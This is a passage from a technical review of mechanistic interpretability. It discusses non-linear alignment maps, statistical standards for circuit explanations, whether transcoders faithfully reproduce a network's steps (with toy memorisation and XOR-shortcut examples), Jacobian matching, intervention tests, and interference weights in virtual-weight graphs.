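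In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be anything, then under certain conditions every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The main conditions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinguishable, that for every possible output, some activity in each layer can produce it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps.

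Roughly, the theorem holds because a layer's activity still contains all the information in the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself by recovering the input, computing the algorithm's steps, and, after a swap, setting the activity to values that make the network give the required answer.

The experiments came close to this in practice. With linear maps, a small network trained on the shape puzzle matched the stepwise algorithm much worse in its third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network performs each step. With flexible non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the steps happen.

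Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Using a non-linear map, they matched an algorithm for this task even to models too small to do it and to models with random weights.

Two other results make this problem less severe. One algorithm for the shape puzzle stayed near 50% accuracy even with the flexible map, so a match that exists in theory may be hard to find. The flexible map also failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general method.

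The theorem does not fully apply to transcoder graphs, because each feature reads and writes along fixed directions. The graphs depend on the assumption that the network also represents its concepts along such directions. Sutter and colleagues have no general rule for how complicated a map may be, but they advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe this assumption.

### Why restricting the map matters

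Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but question its significance. A researcher can use even a very complicated map to work out how to control a network, so in a minimal sense the network does implement the algorithm. However, people usually want an explanation that lets them predict what a system will do in untested situations.

The two circuits for the shape puzzle illustrate the difference. The direct circuit has no unit for the right pair, but a researcher can define one whose value is "match" whenever the left-pair unit and the answer agree. For example, if the left pair matches and the answer is "yes", the right pair must match too. With this definition, the direct circuit also implements the stepwise algorithm. But to imitate setting the left pair to "match", the researcher has to rewrite the rule for the answer so that it depends only on the right pair, which changes how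 the circuit works and not just the value of one unit.

If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by using the stepwise method, the method should also work with arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell whether two arrows match. Describing the direct circuit as stepwise gives no such reason to expect it to solve the arrow puzzle. Someone constructed that description to fit the known cases, and the circuit may have no way of applying the stepwise method to new ones.

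Restricting the map can therefore prevent the researcher from adding the algorithm. Some evidence suggests that the restriction helps with prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate the steps of an algorithm in a model. Their findings helped predict whether the model would handle new versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

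But linear maps may be too strict for some networks. Small recurrent networks can store a sequence of symbols in a way that no linear map recovers. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal step stored non-linearly, and they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. A researcher who uses linear maps assumes something about the network, and could test that assumption by checking predictions on new inputs.

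### The dead salmon and a statistical proposal

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since its methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Correcting for multiple tests was enough to remove the false result in the salmon study. For neural networks, the paper considers non-unique explanations the deeper problem and traces them to two causes.

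One problem is underspecification, where the observations cannot distinguish between rival explanations, as with the recordings from the two puzzle circuits. It mainly affects methods that only record activity, and researchers can reduce it by restricting what counts as an explanation.

The other problem is overdetermination, where a network has several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose neurons P and Q both detect French text, and the output needs only one of them. A circuit with either neuron alone fully reproduces the behaviour. Removing just one has no effect, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. Removing both stops the behaviour, which shows that the network needs at least one of them. Testing more combinations of interventions can uncover such cases, but in a large network researchers don't know in advance which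 combinations to try.

The paper proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first choose the questions that the explanation should answer, such as what the network would output if a given neuron were silent. They also choose which kinds of explanation to allow, and a measure of error $D$. The score of an explanation $e$ is its average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[D\bigl(\text{network's answer to } q,\; \text{answer of } e \text{ to } q\bigr)\bigr]$$

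If a single explanation has the lowest score, the chosen questions identify it. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. In the French example, circuits P and Q tie on every question about a single surviving neuron, and the description "either P or Q is enough" also answers the question about removing both. Asking fewer questions cannot break such a tie.

Researchers should also run the same analysis on networks that lack the supposed mechanism, such as copies with some weights reset or copies saved early in training. Suppose a circuit in the trained network scores 0.9 for faithfulness, and the best score among 20 comparison networks is 0.6. If the trained network were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of scoring highest. If the comparison networks also reached 0.9, the original score would not be evidence of a learned mechanism.

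This comparison can expose a false discovery, but it can't show which of two circuits is right if both beat the altered networks. Researchers can also pick questions that favour their preferred explanation. The paper recommends that they report their choice so that readers can judge it.

The proposal does not cover exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses, so it is compatible with how Ameisen and colleagues use an attribution graph before any intervention. It requires comparisons and alternatives only once researchers present the graph's paths as mechanisms of the original network.

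### Several descriptions at once

More than one description of a system can be correct. Geiger and colleagues show this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items and swapping those in the wrong order. A full description includes every comparison. A shorter one gives only the list after each pass, and the shortest gives only the sorted list. Each shorter description can be derived from a longer one by leaving out or merging details, so the descriptions cannot contradict each other.

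A coarser description can be the better explanation. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red will peck at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson colour caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one.

The explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted are different, because they compete at the same level. They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same aim and simplify in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Even this incompatibility may not matter for some purposes. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues' critique that an explanation is useful if it lets people predict and control a model, whether or not it is the only one.

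Joshi and colleagues answer that this usefulness may not last. Two explanations that fit every tested prompt can make different predictions about a new one, and a researcher who has not ruled out the alternatives cannot know when a successful method will stop working. The risk is small for someone who wants to change one answer on one prompt, but larger for someone who relies on a circuit to predict how a model will behave after deployment.

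A diagram of six supernodes, or groups of features, and a circuit graph of several hundred features can both correctly describe the same computation. The diagram is a sound summary if changing a whole group has the effect that its arrows predict. Two diagrams with the same level of detail but different intermediate steps are competing explanations. To choose between them, researchers need an intervention for which the diagrams predict different results.

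## Does the replacement model compute as the original does?

A graph built from transcoders explains the original network only if the transcoders get from one layer to the next in the same way as the network does. The first disagreement among the three positions is about this assumption. Ameisen and colleagues call the property mechanistic faithfulness and measure it by making the same change in the original and replacement models and comparing the effects.

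### Why a match at every layer is not enough

The two circuits for the shape puzzle showed that models can give the same answer every time and still take different steps. Transcoders are more constrained because they also have to match every layer's output. Olah (2025) suggests in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably have to be the same program.

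A transcoder can still differ from the original within a layer. It only has to match the layer on its training data, and two functions can agree on all of that data and differ elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error in training might have learned a fundamentally different function. A cross-layer transcoder can also differ across layers, since its early features can supply a later layer's output without using anything the layers in between have computed.

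Real transcoders only approximately match the layers they replace, and small errors can matter a lot. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained its transcoders with an extra term, a "bridging loss", that helps their outputs work with the layers that follow. Without this term, reconstruction error stayed very low, but the predictions drifted further from the target model's when transcoder layers replaced its own, especially at the end of the network.

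### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can go wrong within one layer. The original network turns each number in a list into its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

If $x_i$ is 0.7, the first neuron outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0. If $x_i$ is −0.7, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.7. Each output of the network depends on only one input. In the training data, each input is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network learns the same two features for each input.

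Olah then repeated one input many times. This data point, $p$, has a 1 in its first three places and a 0 everywhere else. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature, whose contribution to the output is

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(k\, p^{\top} x - b)$$

with constants $k$ and $b$. The feature fires on $p$ and writes $p$. The original treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something the original never did. The features for the first three numbers changed as well and stopped firing on $p$.

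An invented version with simple weights shows the consequences. Set $k$ to 1 and $b$ to 2, and let the feature for the first number be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, with matching features for the second and third. Leaving negative inputs aside, the two models compare as follows:

| First three inputs | Original's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0 |
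| 1, 1, 1 (the repeated point) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0.8 | 1, 1, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

Lowering the third input from 1 to 0.8 changes one output in the original and three in the transcoder. A graph of the transcoder's computation on $p$ would show the third input as a cause of the first output, though it is not one in the original. If inputs like the one in the last row are rare, this mistake barely raises the training error.

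The transcoder memorises $p$ because this makes its activity sparser. Computing the three absolute values separately takes three active features, while memorising $p$ takes one. The sparsity penalty is roughly $\lambda$ times the number of active features, so memorising lowers it by about $2\lambda$ each time $p$ appears. If $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, the average reduction is about $2\lambda r$, which depends on the product of sparsity weight and repetition. Olah varied both and found that this product determined whether such features formed.

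Ordinary text contains many repeated passages, and language models memorise some of them. A feature that fires on one such passage could describe the model correctly or be an artifact of the transcoder, and reconstruction error can be low in either case. Olah describes the note as informal and its claims as low-confidence. One counterexample is enough to show that a close fit doesn't guarantee faithfulness, but it doesn't show how often transcoders of language models fail this way.

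### Matching responses as well as outputs

At the repeated point, the two models have the same outputs but respond differently to a small change. A layer's Jacobian records these responses in a matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the first three numbers at $p$, the Jacobians in the invented example are

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

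Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared differences between the entries to the training loss. Here they come to 6. Real layers have thousands of inputs and outputs, so computing the whole matrix would cost too much. But a random vector $v$ gives the right answer on average, up to a constant factor:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}} \rVert_F^2 \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\,v \rVert^2$$

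In the example, if each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1, the right-hand side is 12 when all three signs agree and 4 otherwise. All three agree in a quarter of cases, so the average is 6.

The Jacobian is a natural thing to compare because it depends on a layer's weights but not on arbitrary choices about how to write them down. For a layer of ReLU neurons, it is a sum over the neurons that are active on the input:

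$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} w_i^{\mathrm{out}} \left(w_i^{\mathrm{in}}\right)^{\top}$$

Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change this sum, and neither does reordering the neurons. When Olah added the new term to the loss, the memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the three repeated numbers were still slightly distorted.

The remedy is imperfect because a transcoder can learn features with large weights and very negative biases. These features barely fire, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but they still have a large effect on the Jacobian. Olah found that a penalty closer to a true count of active features, like the tanh penalty in circuit tracing, reduces this problem. Superposition also makes a perfect match undesirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian should have one large component for that concept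 and nine small ones for other things those neurons help to represent. A transcoder that reproduced all ten components would also model side effects of how the network stores the concept.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well the Jacobians of six existing transcoders match those of the MLPs they approximate, in Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. A score of 1 means the two matrices point in the same direction. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. Features that resemble single neurons accounted for almost all of the transcoders' match, while the other features scored only about 0.1 in most layers.

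This favours tracing neurons, because the features that differ most from neurons are the main reason to train a transcoder. Those features may still describe well what a layer represents, but these measurements give little evidence that they respond to small changes the way the layer does.

### Two steps turned into one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how a transcoder can go wrong across layers. Its researchers built a two-layer network by hand that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The answer is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons, one for each way in which a pair can differ:

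$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is 1 and b is −1, then $e$ is 1. If a and b are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The second layer has one neuron, which checks whether both pairs differ:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. In effect, it looks up the answer in a table. Four of the features each detect one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate values and the final one. The other four detect that one of the pairs is equal.

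An intervention between the layers exposes the difference. Take the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1:

| | Original | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| First layer's output | e = 1, g = 1 | e = 1, g = 1 |
| Second layer's output | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1, written by a first-layer feature |
| Second layer's output after setting e to 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

A per-layer transcoder of the same network did learn the second step. Its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, although the residual stream also contained the original inputs.

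The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it increases much more when another feature is active than when an active feature has another decoder vector. A feature's penalty is the tanh of its activity times a constant times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Concatenating two vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, not 2. If the activity times the constant is 1, the penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76 for writing to one layer and tanh(1.41) = 0.89 for writing to two. Writing to the second layer therefore adds 0.13 to the penalty, while a separate second-layer feature would add 0.76.

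Inactive features add nothing to the penalty, so a transcoder can use a large lookup table with little penalty if it has enough features. With 20 pairs of inputs instead of two, the original design would need 41 neurons, but a lookup table would have to cover over a million input combinations for which the answer is true. The transcoder's limited number of features should therefore rule out lookup tables for most computations with many possible inputs, though perhaps not for passages that recur word for word. Other kinds of one-step shortcut may need fewer features.

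The Boolean network also shows why matching outputs are weak grounds for ruling out a poor transcoder, as researchers sometimes do. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuit of a certain kind in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and concludes that a poor transcoder is not the reason, because the replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. But the Boolean network's transcoder agrees with its original on every input, and a researcher who searched that transcoder for the second step would not find it.

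### Objections to the Boolean example

In public discussion of the study, one reader asked for inputs, such as values between −1 and 1, on which the transcoder and the original give different outputs. The reader thought a substitute's steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers agreed that such a test would be useful but consider faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and their outputs would match on every input.

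The two sides are closer than this suggests, because an intervention is also an unfamiliar situation. Setting $e$ to 0 immediately makes the Boolean transcoder predict wrongly. Someone who cares only about prediction therefore still has reason to worry if they plan to change the model's activity, or to infer from a graph what would happen if part of the network failed.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute this function and asked whether it matters that the transcoder found a single-layer solution. The researchers replied that people use transcoders to learn how the original solved the task, and the original used two steps.

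As a fix, the researchers also proposed adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors, so that writing to two layers counts double. A reader who had tried this on Qwen3 models saw little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers. This may be because the tanh levels off. Doubling the length raises the penalty only from 0.76 to tanh(2) = 0.96, so writing to a second layer still adds far less than a new feature would. Another proposal, which the researchers had not tested, is to let features write only to the next few layers. This would prevent the longest jumps but still allow shorter ones.

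### Signs of the shortcut in language models

For a real language model, nobody knows the true steps in advance, so the evidence is indirect. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small in the same way and counted the active features in each layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the counts were similar across layers.

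They also drew graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders released by other groups. With per-layer transcoders, features from all depths contributed about equally to the most likely next token. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

Both patterns fit the theory, but they also fit cross-layer features working as intended, with a single early feature replacing a chain of near-copies. That would move activity towards the early layers without skipping any step that changes the information, so the counts are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

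The per-layer and cross-layer graphs also disagree about how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features contribute to this prediction. One promotes all forms of the word, including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. In this account, much of the prediction comes from general knowledge of grammar and some from memorisation. The cross-layer graph has no group for present-tense verbs. Its features connect mainly to the first two layers, which suggests that the model simply recalls the text.

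The verb features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them in the licence made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and suppressing them in an invented licence had a similar effect. These features therefore have a real and fairly general influence on the model, which the cross-layer graph omits.

One reader objected that this might just be a feature missing from one transcoder. The researchers answered that their theory predicts such omissions and that they were working on more cases. They also concede that the cross-layer account could be right, in which case the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder. The steering results count against this, but steering along a direction can change a model's output even if the model makes little use of that direction on its own.

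### What the method's developers measured

Ameisen and colleagues had reported the same trade-off when they introduced the method. In their graphs of a prompt about capital cities, the average path length from the prompt's tokens to the output was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to be broken by a missing feature, which would make their origin impossible to trace.

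On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 made of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merges them into features in the first layer. If the merged features all have the same function, the merged version is a coarser description of the same process. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of features keep reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the interaction also happens in the original model, their transcoder is unfaithful to it.

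They then tested how well graphs predict the effects of changes in general. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn from the original model's computation and recorded the effect on later features. They compared these effects with each feature's influence on each later one in the graph, both direct and indirect. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the graph ranks all the effects correctly and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

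This is good evidence that the graphs are informative about the original, but the test is easier to pass for three reasons. First, direct connections are almost bound to pass, as they were in the case studies. Second, influence has no sign, so the test compared it with the absolute size of each effect, and a graph that confused activation with suppression would have scored just as well. Third, the test removes only features that the transcoder has, so it cannot find a step that the transcoder lacks.

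The Boolean network illustrates the last problem. Suppose a researcher takes the lookup feature for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 and subtracts everything it writes from the original's MLP outputs. The intermediate values and the final answer all drop to zero, as the transcoder's graph predicts. If the researcher subtracts only what the feature writes to the first layer, the original's second neuron switches off and the answer still drops to zero. Both experiments appear to confirm the transcoder's graph, even though it omits the original's second step.

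A second test by Ameisen and colleagues is better suited to finding missing steps. They made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original, with attention patterns frozen in both, and compared how the change spread from layer to layer. They altered features and also added random directions to the residual stream, which can disturb activity that no feature represents.

One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, as expected for vectors of equal length with that similarity. As errors accumulated over the following layers, the direction of the replacement model's response gradually became less accurate, while its size could become completely wrong.

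Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLPs' outputs more accurately, but their responses to changes were slightly less faithful in direction and considerably less faithful in size. In language models, as in toy ones, a better fit to the outputs therefore does not guarantee more similar steps. Some of the error may not come from the transcoders, though. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes of the responses are wrong because the local model keeps its normalisation fixed, while the original rescales its activity after a change.

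Per-layer transcoders matched direction about as well as the cross-layer one. Their errors were smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster. This is evidence against the view that cross-layer transcoders are, on average, much less faithful than per-layer ones. Errors also accumulate in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that both kinds of transcoder preserved a model's performance when they replaced its last few MLPs, but not when they replaced all of them at every position.

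### Removing features in an image model

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a similar test on FLUX.1 schnell, a model that turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in four steps. They used per-layer transcoders, with separate ones for the parts of the network that process text and the parts that process images. For each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features. They removed these one at a time from the original model and measured the effect on the other 29, which gave 870 pairs per graph.

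| Part of the model the graph explains | Mean rank correlation | Range over graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Text | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 |

These averages are close to the 0.72 from the language model, even though the rest of the original model could respond as usual. But among pairs with similar predicted influence, the actual effects could differ by a factor of ten or more, so the graphs were better at identifying strong connections than at predicting the size of a given change's effect. The researchers took the 86 graphs from their case studies, so the graphs are not a random sample, but they did not choose pairs within each graph by whether the prediction worked.

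*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single feature of a cross-layer transcoder usually had no effect on the behaviour under study. In Gemma 2 2B, only about 185 features on average had any effect when removed. The paper attributes this to redundancy, with other features making up for the loss. A null result for one feature is therefore weak evidence that a graph is wrong.

### Changing a fact in the original

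In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited Gemma 2 2B with MEMIT, which rewrites a fact by adjusting the weights of several MLP layers. In one example, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then drew graphs of the edited model using a cross-layer transcoder trained on the original model.

The replacement score measures how much influence on the output comes through features rather than errors. On prompts about the edited fact, it fell by a median of about 0.3 over 20 edits, while completeness, the more lenient score, fell by about 0.06. Neither score changed appreciably on prompts about related facts that the edit should not have affected. When the researchers edited ten facts in one model instead of one, the replacement score on edited prompts fell further, from 0.47 to 0.36.

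Even a perfect copy of the old MLPs would fail to reproduce the new ones, so the drop does not show that the transcoder misdescribed the unedited model. The experiment is more useful as a check on the scores, because the researchers knew which mechanism had changed. The edit clearly affected the replacement score but hardly affected completeness, so someone who looked only at completeness could mistake an outdated transcoder for a good one.

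However, both scores depend on errors in reproducing the MLPs' outputs, and an edit changes those outputs. The Boolean transcoder reproduces every output but computes them in the wrong way, so it has no errors and would receive the maximum score on both.

Friedman and Song also tried to repair the transcoder by training it further on the edited model, with little success. They used general Wikipedia text and stopped once the transcoder's overall performance was as good as before the edit. It met this standard at the first check, after 100 training steps. The result shows that such training does little to repair the transcoder for a single edited fact, but leaves open whether training on text about the fact would work.

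### An experiment that could decide between the graphs

To find out whether a transcoder has skipped a step, researchers need to disturb that step in the original network. The researchers who built the Boolean network recommend blocking information from passing from one layer to the next. The behaviour should persist if the later layer only amplifies what the earlier one computed, and break down if the later layer turns that intermediate result into something new.

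The MIT licence is a suitable test case. The per-layer graph implies that information about present-tense verbs passes through the middle of the network on its way to "sell", while the cross-layer graph implies that the model can do without it. To avoid favouring either transcoder, researchers could find the relevant direction from the network's own activity, for example by comparing prompts with and without lists of verbs. They could then remove this direction from the residual stream in the middle layers and see whether the model still prefers "sell" to "selling". Removing random directions of the same size would show how much damage any disturbance does. If the model still preferred "sell", they would also need to check that the network had no second copy of the information.

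Such an experiment would settle only one case. To learn how often transcoders skip steps, researchers would have to choose prompts at random and record each graph's predictions, including the sign and size of the effects, before intervening. None of these studies did so. Larger hand-built networks could show how big the lookup table can get before transcoders stop skipping steps. If they stopped once the table needed thousands of entries, the risk in language models would lie mainly with text that appears many times in the training data, such as licences.

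## What sparsity and weights show about connections

Even when a replacement model takes the same steps as the original, a reader has to decide which connections matter. A connection may seem important because its weight is large or because it is one of the few edges in a sparse graph. The strength of that evidence depends on why the weight is large or what made the graph sparse.

### Reading weights in a vision model

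The hope of reading mechanisms from weights comes from early work on the image classifier InceptionV1. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes small circle detectors built from curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues described how the network combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog head. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program that an engineer has to decipher without the source code.

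*Curve Circuits* (2021) used the weights to explain how InceptionV1 detects curves, then tested the explanation by building a network by hand that used the same ideas. On synthetic curves, the handmade neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did over a range of radii and orientations. The handmade network handled colours and textures less well.

This test is demanding because a vague or mistaken account of the algorithm would probably not have produced working curve detectors. It shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but the evidence that InceptionV1 uses it is still the trained weights from which the researchers derived it. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the researchers' original set.

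Connections were easier to study in InceptionV1 because many early neurons had clear meanings and the network's own weights connected them. In a transformer, a layer can use the output of any earlier layer, so there are far more possible connections, and most of them don't correspond to a single weight.

### Why unrelated features have large weights between them

The virtual weight between two features follows from how they use the residual stream. Suppose a source feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and writes the vector $d_s$. The stream then contains $a_s d_s$ plus everything else, $r$. A target feature $t$ computes its input by multiplying the stream by its reading vector $e_t$:

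$$e_t^{\top}(a_s d_s + r) = a_s\,(d_s^{\top} e_t) + r^{\top} e_t$$

The source contributes its activity times $d_s^{\top} e_t$, so this inner product is the virtual weight. If $d_s$ is (1, 2) and $e_t$ is (0.4, 0.1), the weight is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A cross-layer feature writes several vectors, and those that it writes before the target reads all count:

$$V_{st} = \Bigl(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\ell}\Bigr)^{\top} e_t$$

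This number is the same on every prompt. It leaves out anything that attention heads carry from the source to the target.

The inner product is zero only if the two vectors are at right angles, and a stream with 256 dimensions has room for only 256 directions at right angles to one another. Take three features that share two dimensions, with vectors of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. If a later layer reads each feature along the direction in which it was written, the virtual weights are

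$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1s carry each feature forward. The values of −0.5 are interference weights, which exist only because three directions have to fit in a plane.

Random directions typically overlap less in higher dimensions, but some pairs still overlap a lot. Two random directions in 256 dimensions have an inner product of around 0.06. The largest among a million random pairs will be about 0.3, and a transcoder with 10 million features has tens of trillions of pairs. A list of the strongest virtual weights can therefore include many that are large only by chance.

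In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied accidental interference weights in small networks that had to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. They compared the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points. The weights that did the copying were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In this simple case, a weight that reappears in an independently trained network is more likely to have a function.

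The interference weights were also mostly smaller than the useful ones, which is not always true of language models. When Olah and colleagues designed a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could have separated them.

An informal note discusses two definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the weight the network would ideally have if it did not need to compress its features. The other removes the weight and checks whether the network's predictions get worse. Both take too much computation to apply to every pair of features in a large model. The note says its claims should be treated with low confidence.

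An interference weight is still causal, because whenever the source fires, it changes the target's input by exactly the amount the weight implies. But the weight has no useful role in the network's behaviour, so an edge can be causal without belonging to a mechanism.

### Correcting weights with activity

If two features never fire together, a positive weight between them normally has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the connections of 1,000 features in their 18-layer model, using about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that never fired on the same token. Some of these pairs might fire together in a larger sample, so the result suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

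One correction, expected residual attribution, multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activity, counting only tokens on which the target also fires:

$$\mathrm{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\bigr]\, V_{st}$$

Weak activity is often hard to interpret, so a variant gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

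The three pairs of features from the start of this report show what the corrections do. Suppose a text has ten tokens. The Copenhagen feature fires on two of them with an activity of 2, and the Denmark feature fires on the same two with an activity of 1. Denmark also fires with an activity of 2 on a third token, where Copenhagen is inactive. The average in the first formula is (2 + 2)/10 = 0.4, so the expected attribution is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For the variant, the average product is (2 × 1 + 2 × 1)/10 = 0.4, and Denmark's average activity is also 0.4. Their ratio is 1, so the weight stays at 0.6.

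| Pair | Virtual weight | Expected attribution | Target-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Copenhagen" → "Denmark" | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| "Polish surname" → "closing bracket in code" | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Web address" → "internet protocol" | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "Python code" → "snake" | −5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections remove the surname's large but unused weight. The web address pair previously had a weight of 0, but some overlap is almost inevitable in a crowded stream, so here its weight is 0.08. The two features fire together on five of the ten tokens, the web address feature at 10 and the protocol feature at 4. This pair now ranks above Copenhagen and Denmark on both measures. Yet the web address feature contributes only 0.8 of the protocol feature's activity of 4, and without it the protocol feature would still fire at 3.2. Both measures rate the two features as strongly connected mainly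 because they are so often active together.

The last row shows the opposite mistake. Whenever the "Python code" feature fires, it keeps the "snake" feature silent. Because they never fire together, both corrections give zero, even though removing "Python code" might switch "snake" on.

When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the connections of their "say a game name" feature with the target-weighted measure, many more made sense, and sensible ones from the original list, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee, remained. But they also found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights received high scores and that the measure handled inhibition poorly. A ranking that relies on activity brings back some of the ambiguity of correlation.

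Another approach is to study fewer features. For addition, researchers kept only the features that fired on at least 10 of 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable, and together they formed a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. This approach works when researchers can list the inputs that belong to a task, which is harder for a behaviour such as deception.

### Scoring every weight in a one-layer model

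*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines this question in a one-layer transformer trained on real text, with a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP, then multiplied out the network's matrices to get 331 million virtual weights, one for each direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. With an added term for the transcoder's error, this expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

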